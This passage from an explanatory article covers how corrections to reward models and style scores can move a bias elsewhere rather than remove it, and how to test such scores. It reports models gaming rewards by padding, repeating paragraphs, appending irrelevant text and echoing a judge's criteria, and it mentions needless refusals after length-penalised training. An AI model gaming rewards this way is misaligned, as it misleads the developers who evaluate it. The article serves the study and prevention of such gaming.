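| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test texts are the same in every row, so any score computed from those texts is also the same, even if the researcher knows the true quality of each one. Adding more features or kinds of score to the test doesn't help, because the rows differ in the text that the model in training writes.

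Fixed tests can still be useful, because the theorem shows only that they can fail, not how often they do. Lamparth and colleagues mention a study of ten reward models that used other reward models in place of readers. Accuracy on RewardBench correlated at 0.75 with how well the reward models worked in best-of-n and at 0.61 with how well they worked in reinforcement learning. Accuracy was therefore informative, but reward models with similar accuracy still produced quite different results.

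Under a second theorem, a researcher can tell which of the four outcomes occurred by collecting answers from the model trained with the original reward and the one trained with the corrected reward, then comparing their quality and every other feature the training pressure might have shifted to. This is nearly true by definition, since the outcomes are defined by changes in quality and in those features. One debatable part of the definition is that it counts a change in either direction as relocation, so a correction that happened to make an overconfident model less confident would count.

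The practical advice is therefore to try the corrected reward model in best-of-n sampling or a short training run, and to report at least the changes in quality, length, stated confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend using two starting models from different families, because the outcome can depend on which one is used.

They also ask for the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction. If a correction halves every score, the answers keep the same ranking, but the penalty for moving away from the starting model counts twice as much relative to the scores, so training changes the model less. When quality falls, they suggest trying the correction at partial strength. If a weaker version improves quality, the full correction was too strong. Otherwise, the correction is probably removing something readers need.

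### Testing two published corrections again

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two corrections on five reward models. One was Huang and colleagues' fitted length effect. The other, by Fein and colleagues, compares a reward model's internal activity on long and short answers, finds the direction in which the two differ, and removes the part of the activity along that direction before the model computes its score.

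A small model wrote 64 answers to each request, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The table gives the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same request. It also gives how often the corrected reward model's pick beat the uncorrected model's pick, controlling for length.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Fitted effect subtracted | Direction removed | Win rate, fitted effect | Win rate, direction |
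|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Across all requests together, subtracting the fitted effect almost eliminated the correlation, cutting its average size from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same request, and among those the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Four of the five reward models ended up preferring shorter answers.

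A likely reason is that requests call for answers of different lengths. If requests for detailed plans get long answers with high rewards, and simple questions get short answers with lower ones, reward will rise with length across requests even if it doesn't among answers to the same request. Subtracting the overall trend then penalises the longer of two answers to the same request, even though its length didn't raise its reward.

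The losses in quality were mostly small. With the fitted effect, the lowest win rate was 48.2%, though the length control behind these win rates is imperfect. The clearest harm was on mathematics problems, where the accuracy of the AllenAI model's picks fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing the direction worked better with four of the five reward models but worse with the AllenAI one. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so they were comparing their own method with somebody else's.

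### What the published evidence leaves open

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward models or preference training. None reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. In five, answer quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the re-test above. Twelve others reported better answers after training or selection but did not track the other features that mattered. The remaining 13 did not measure or isolate the correction's effect on answer quality.

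"None of 30" sounds worse than it is, because the standard requires researchers to list and measure all the features that might absorb the pressure, and the same paper proposes and applies it. Some of the 12 may well have removed a bias cleanly. One reported that a corrected reward model raised a length-controlled win rate from 33% to 52% with shorter answers, though its results can't rule out that the new model also sounds more certain than it should.

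Direct evidence that correcting a length bias in training shifts the bias to confidence comes from one small model, one reward model and one set of training requests. There may be a similar effect in a separate experiment, where larger models had a problem with needless refusals after training with a length penalty, but nobody compared the number of refusals with and without the penalty. Frontier developers use much larger models and more elaborate rewards, so the effect could be weaker or stronger there.

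The verdict also depends on what the researchers track. If they had tested only length and MMLU, the strongest penalty would have looked like a complete success, with shorter answers and no loss of accuracy. They found a problem because they also tested TriviaQA and stated confidence. Lamparth and colleagues accept that even their own test could support only a claim of "no substitution within the measured panel". They did not measure politeness or formatting in the 12 training runs, so the penalty may have changed those too.

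## How to test and use a style score

A score is hard to correct once a model has learned to exploit it, so developers do better to start with one that has fewer weaknesses to exploit. Several designs help, but each has drawbacks, and developers still have to find out from readers how far they can optimize a model for the score before its writing gets worse.

### A range instead of a maximum

A score that always rises with brevity, or with length, never gives a model a reason to stop. A target range does. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, used one to train a model that writes texts of several thousand words. Another language model guessed a suitable range for each request, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. With a range from a to b and an upper limit m, a text of n words gets

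length score = 1 if n is between a and b

length score = n / a if n is below a

length score = (m − n) / (m − b) if n is above b.

Suppose a landlord sets a range of 25 to 45 words for the lease notice, with m = 90. The original 33-word notice scores 1, and so does the tidier 27-word version. The nine-word notice scores 0.36, and a padded 60-word version scores 0.67. Cutting below 25 words lowers the score. SlopBench's length score has an upper limit but no lower one, so the nine-word notice would have scored perfectly on it.

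A target range suits any feature that improves writing up to a point and then makes it worse, as density did in the news summaries. The range can be approximate. In the earlier example where quality is s − 0.25s², every score from 1 to 3 gives at least three-quarters of the maximum quality. But a range of 3 to 5 would keep the model's scores where quality falls from 0.75 to −1.25, so someone has to ask readers roughly where the peak is.

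Someone also has to set the range for each kind of request. Roongta and colleagues set SlopBench's limits themselves and concede that human answers to the same tasks would have been a better basis. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) bases its length penalty on human answers. The penalty is zero while a reply's length stays within a set ratio of what a person wrote in the same place. Outside that range, it grows steadily up to a cap, and it grows faster for replies that are too short than for those that are too long.

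Wu and colleagues warn that models may easily reach the required length range by writing nearly identical paragraphs, so they also penalised repetition. They put the scores for length, writing quality and format on a common scale before averaging them, because otherwise the score with the largest numbers could dominate. Their model did well in comparisons judged by people, but they did not train a version without the length range, so it's unclear how much the range contributed.

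### Comparing with human texts of the same kind

Human writing can supply ranges for many features at once, provided it comes from the right register. A register is a variety of language tied to a situation, such as news or conversation. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) compared seven open models with people in five registers: conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, amateur fiction and BBC news.

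For each human text they wrote a prompt that described the situation or topic without quoting the text, and had each model respond. They then counted Biber's 67 features in every text. A formula turns the counts for any two texts into a similarity, which is 1 if the counts are identical and close to 0 if they are very different. The distance between the human and the machine texts is

distance = H + M − 2C,

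where H is the average similarity between two human texts, M the average between two machine texts, and C the average between one of each. If the two collections are alike, all three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero.

This catches a problem that comparing averages would miss. If a model gave every article exactly the average human sentence length, its average would match that of people, but its texts would be too alike. In four of the five registers, the models tended to vary less than people did.

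The method also has a sensible baseline, the distance between two random samples of human texts. That distance was almost always below about 0.0025, and every model was further than that from human texts in every register. The ranking of the models changed with the register. Alibaba's Qwen models were closest to human texts in conversation, fiction and news, while Apertus 70B, a fully open model, was closest in academic and how-to writing. Rewording the prompts for conversation changed the distances but hardly affected the ranking.

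This method needs a lot of text. Nieth and colleagues used 600 texts of about 400 tokens from each source in each register, and the feature counts are unreliable for shorter texts. The lease notice is about a tenth of that length, so a landlord couldn't use the method on it.

They suggest that developers could train models to reduce the distance, but warn that a small distance doesn't guarantee fluency, correct facts or a convincing story. The human texts may also be poorly written. If a model wrote clearer letters than a housing office's old ones, its distance from them would increase and its score would get worse.

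### Capping the reward and attaching a condition

Another way to limit the damage is to make style worth little, and worth nothing when the content is wrong. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, applied both rules in a method called DIVER, which rewards a model for solving mathematics problems in different ways:

reward = 1 + λ × min(d, σ) if the answer is correct

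reward = 0 if it is wrong.

Here d is how much the solution differs from the model's other solutions to the same problem, σ is the cap, and λ sets how much variety counts. λ was lowered as training went on.

When every answer received the bonus, or only wrong ones did, the answers became extremely long and accuracy on test problems dropped sharply. A length penalty stopped the answers from growing longer but left accuracy poor. When only correct answers received the bonus, the best version averaged 43.1 on six mathematics tests, compared with 40.7 for similar training without the bonus.

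The likely reason is that on hard problems variety is much easier to achieve than a correct answer. The training method makes this worse because it compares each answer with the others to the same problem and rescales the differences. If all eight answers are wrong, only variety separates them, and the rescaling gives even a tiny bonus full influence over what the model learns. Hu and colleagues also prove that adding the bonus to every answer can't change which behaviour is best in the long run, but that was the version that did badly in practice, so the proof is not much protection against bad results.

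Requiring a correct final answer is also a fairly weak condition, because the model that Chen and colleagues trained for variety solved its problems correctly and then added irrelevant text.

For the lease notice, the condition could be that every required fact is present, with a small, capped bonus for lexical diversity. The confusing version with "the tenancy" and "the paperwork" would still pass, because it contains all the facts. It would tie with the original if the bonus stopped growing at a type–token ratio of 0.60, since both versions exceed that (0.73 for the confusing version and 0.61 for the original), but it would score higher if the cap were 0.75.

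### Weights fitted to human ratings

Roongta and colleagues chose SlopBench's weights by hand. It seems better to fit them to readers' ratings. *Human-Aligned Long-Form Evaluation (HALF-Eval)* (Jain, 2025) describes an Amazon system that does this. An LLM judge marks a text out of ten on each question in a short checklist, such as whether an article has enough detail and evidence. A regression then combines the marks so that the total is as close as possible to people's overall ratings.

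The alternative is to average the judge's marks. The table shows how far each method's overall score was from the human rating on a ten-point scale.

| Kind of text | Average error, fitted weights | Average error, plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 1.43 | 1.28 |
| Blogs | 2.04 | 2.01 |
| Essays | 3.14 | 4.29 |

Fitting the weights helped only with essays, which is odd because the essay weights were borrowed from articles and blogs. When people filled in the checklist themselves, the error fell to 0.66 for articles and 0.075 for blogs. So most of the error probably comes from the judge's marks, and changing the weights can't correct much of it.

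The human ratings were also unreliable, as Jain acknowledges. Cohen's kappa between raters was 0.30 for articles and 0.16 for blogs, and another measure of agreement was negative, which means that ratings of the same text were less alike than ratings of different texts. Half of the texts had been deliberately damaged, some with spelling mistakes, random capitals and shuffled paragraphs, so weights fitted to them may be good at detecting damage but poor at telling a decent article from an excellent one.

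Jain then used the score to try to improve the writing. Detail and evidence carried the most weight for articles, so the new prompt asked for longer texts with more of both. The average score rose from 7.56 to 8.78, and the share of articles rated high-quality rose from 75% to 100%. For essays, that share rose from 0% to 100%. Only the score measured these gains, and nobody reported asking people whether the new texts were better. Once every text is rated high-quality, that share can't guide further changes.

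### Separate results instead of a total

A developer can avoid choosing weights by reporting each feature separately. Roongta and colleagues do this with their four counts and also give results for each kind of writing. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest slop score for email (20.3) and workplace chat (13.5) but scored 40.4 on social posts, where the best model scored 20.6. Kimi K2.6 had the lowest total without coming first in any of the four. Someone who wants help with email would learn more from the email score than from the total.

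Separate results are harder to game because a gain on one measure can't hide a loss on another. But when the results conflict, someone still has to decide how many extra words are acceptable in exchange for one fewer stock phrase. A training program also needs a single number, so a developer who trains on the results has to weight and combine them again.

### Checking with a second detector

If a model's writing has improved, a detector that played no part in its training should also score it higher. The two detectors' results will often differ when the model has only learned to raise the first one's score. *SAGA* (Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues, 2026) used this check when training models to write more grammatical Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian. The reward combined lexical diversity with the output of a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The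 check used a second parser, Stanza, which was trained on different data and never contributed to the reward.

They flagged a trained model if any of these happened:

- the share of its sentences that the reward parser accepted exceeded Stanza's quality score (from 0 to 1) by more than 0.20
- its lexical diversity fell by more than 0.10 from the untrained model's
- more than 15% of its four-word runs were repeats.

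The Danish results show why the reward alone isn't enough. The middle column is the share of texts in which the reward parser found at least one valid sentence.

| Reward used in training | Reward parser's success rate | Gap between parsers |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 99.5% | 0.10 |
| Without lexical diversity | 98.5% | 0.22 |
| Without the bonus for any valid sentence | 77.0% | 0.27 |
| Pass or fail instead of graded scores | 69.0% | 0.29 |

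Leaving out lexical diversity makes almost no difference when measured with the first parser, but it more than doubles the gap between the parsers, pushing the gap over the limit.

The limits don't carry over to other projects. In Icelandic the gap was 0.465 before any training, because Stanza was trained on historical Icelandic texts. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues therefore flagged an Icelandic model if the reward parser's success rate rose while Stanza's fell below its starting point. They flagged one rival training method that raised the reward parser's rate from 70.4% to 82.7% and lowered Stanza's from 75.8% to 71.8%. They flagged another whose Stanza rate fell by one point, or four texts out of 400, which could easily be chance.

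They also used the second parser to decide when to stop training. The Danish model kept improving through four rounds, but a second Icelandic round lowered the success rate measured with Stanza from 80.3% to 72.0%, so they kept the Icelandic model from the first round. Each such decision selects a model partly for its score on the second detector, so after enough of them the detector is no longer an independent check.

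Two detectors can also miss the same problem. In Norwegian, both parsers showed large gains and no check found a problem. Native speakers then compared texts from another Norwegian model, trained with the same method, with texts from its untrained version. They chose the trained model's texts 52% of the time, which is about chance. In Danish and Icelandic, they chose the trained model's texts 69% and 80% of the time, leaving out ties.

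When the detector is an LLM judge, the judge itself may change. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, suggest keeping a fixed set of texts and scoring it again from time to time:

drift = 1 − correlation between the new scores and the original ones.

If the drift grows, the judge has started to apply its criteria differently. Nobody seems to have tested how well this check works. It also can't detect a change in the writer, because the texts stay the same. To detect that, Shan and Shao recommend watching for scores that start to diverge from human preferences. They also list typical tricks, including padding an answer to look complete and repeating the judge's own criteria, such as by claiming to have "ensured safety".

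### Showing readers the highest-scoring texts

Most checks of a style score against readers' judgments use ordinary texts, but optimisation selects the texts with the highest scores. In the earlier example, a glitch gives one draft in 1,000 the maximum score. A random sample of 100 drafts would have less than a 10% chance of including a glitched one. If the developer scored 10,000 drafts and read the ten with the highest scores, nearly all of them would probably be glitched. This check takes a few minutes and needs no statistics.

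A fuller test selects more and more strongly for the score and has readers judge the results at each step. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) did this with best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs, for n up to 2,048. It compared several learned reward models with ROUGE, a score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Summaries selected by ROUGE were much worse than those selected by the reward models, and their quality began to decline at a much smaller n.

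The following numbers are invented. A developer has a style score for letters and generates 64 drafts for each of 400 requests. A reader sees the highest-scoring of n drafts beside a random draft for the same request, without knowing which is which, and picks the better letter.

| Drafts scored (n) | Average top score | Readers prefer the top draft | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 50% | 45% to 55% |
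| 4 | 1.03 | 58% | 53% to 63% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 63% | 58% to 68% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 55% | 50% to 60% |

The row for n = 1 compares two random drafts, so it should be near 50%. If it isn't, the test has a flaw, such as readers favouring whichever letter is on the left.

Readers' preference falls by eight points between n = 16 and n = 64, while the average score does not. The standard error of that difference is about 3.5 points, so the fall is probably real and the developer should keep n below 64. The five-point rise from n = 4 to n = 16 is less certain, at about 1.4 standard errors.

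To choose between n = 4 and n = 16, the developer could show readers those two winners side by side. With 1,000 comparisons, the n = 16 draft would have to win more than about 53% of them to be clearly better. Otherwise n = 4 is the safer choice, and it needs a quarter of the drafts. Since readers want different things, the developer could also check whether a 63% average includes a group who consistently prefer the random draft.

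The test can also give a rough stopping point for training. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning produced summaries of similar quality when their average rewards were equal, even though reinforcement learning had moved the model further from its starting point. In the invented example, training would stop when the model's average score reaches about 1.8. But the finding comes from summaries by a small model in 2020, and a model can learn tricks in training that never appear among 64 ordinary drafts. Readers should see the trained model's letters too, and the developer should track the features that nobody meant to change.

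### How many votes it takes

Comparing many models takes more votes than comparing four values of n. Roongta and colleagues estimate that their 18 models would need about 4,500 comparisons, spread evenly, to reduce the standard error of each rating to about 16 Elo points. A model rated 16 Elo points above another wins about 52% of the time. Halving the error to 8 points takes four times as many comparisons, or about 18,000.

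Even 4,500 comparisons can distinguish only fairly different models. Each rating has an error of 16 points, so the difference between two ratings has an error of about 23. Two models must be about 45 points apart for the difference to be clear, which means readers prefer the higher-rated one at least 56% of the time.

More votes would not have made SlopBench's own ratings stable, because the website updated them after every vote by an amount that didn't shrink as votes came in, so recent votes kept moving the ratings up and down. When Roongta and colleagues simulated 18 equally good models, the typical gap between the highest and lowest rating stayed at about 170 points, even with 30 times as many votes. They recommend fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once. They also recommend recording which two texts each voter saw, which the site had not always done. Without that record,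 nobody can check what the preferred texts have in common.

To test whether a style score agrees with the votes, a developer needs more models as well as more votes, because each model adds only one point to the correlation. With 18 models, the 95% interval around a correlation near zero extends about 0.47 either way, however many people vote. With 46 models, it would extend about 0.29.

### Uses that need no further proof

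Some uses of a style score don't depend on readers' opinions of the whole text. For example, a count of long repeated runs of words will find a text stuck in a loop, which is clearly a fault. Some repetition is deliberate, so a person should look at what the program finds before deleting anything.

Overlong answers are just as easy to find. A list of the longest replies relative to their limits would have put DeepSeek V4 Pro's three runaway answers in SlopBench at the top. Extreme values are more useful than the average for finding such answers.

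Style scores can also show that a model has changed. A developer can keep a fixed set of requests, run them again whenever the provider updates the model, and compare each feature with the previous run. The settings have to stay the same, because the system prompt and the degree of randomness also affect style. SlopBench reached seven of its 18 models through resellers or other indirect routes and didn't record the settings, so a later difference in those scores might not come from the model. If the median length of a lease notice grows from 33 to 48 words after an update, someone should read a few of the notices to see what the extra words are for.
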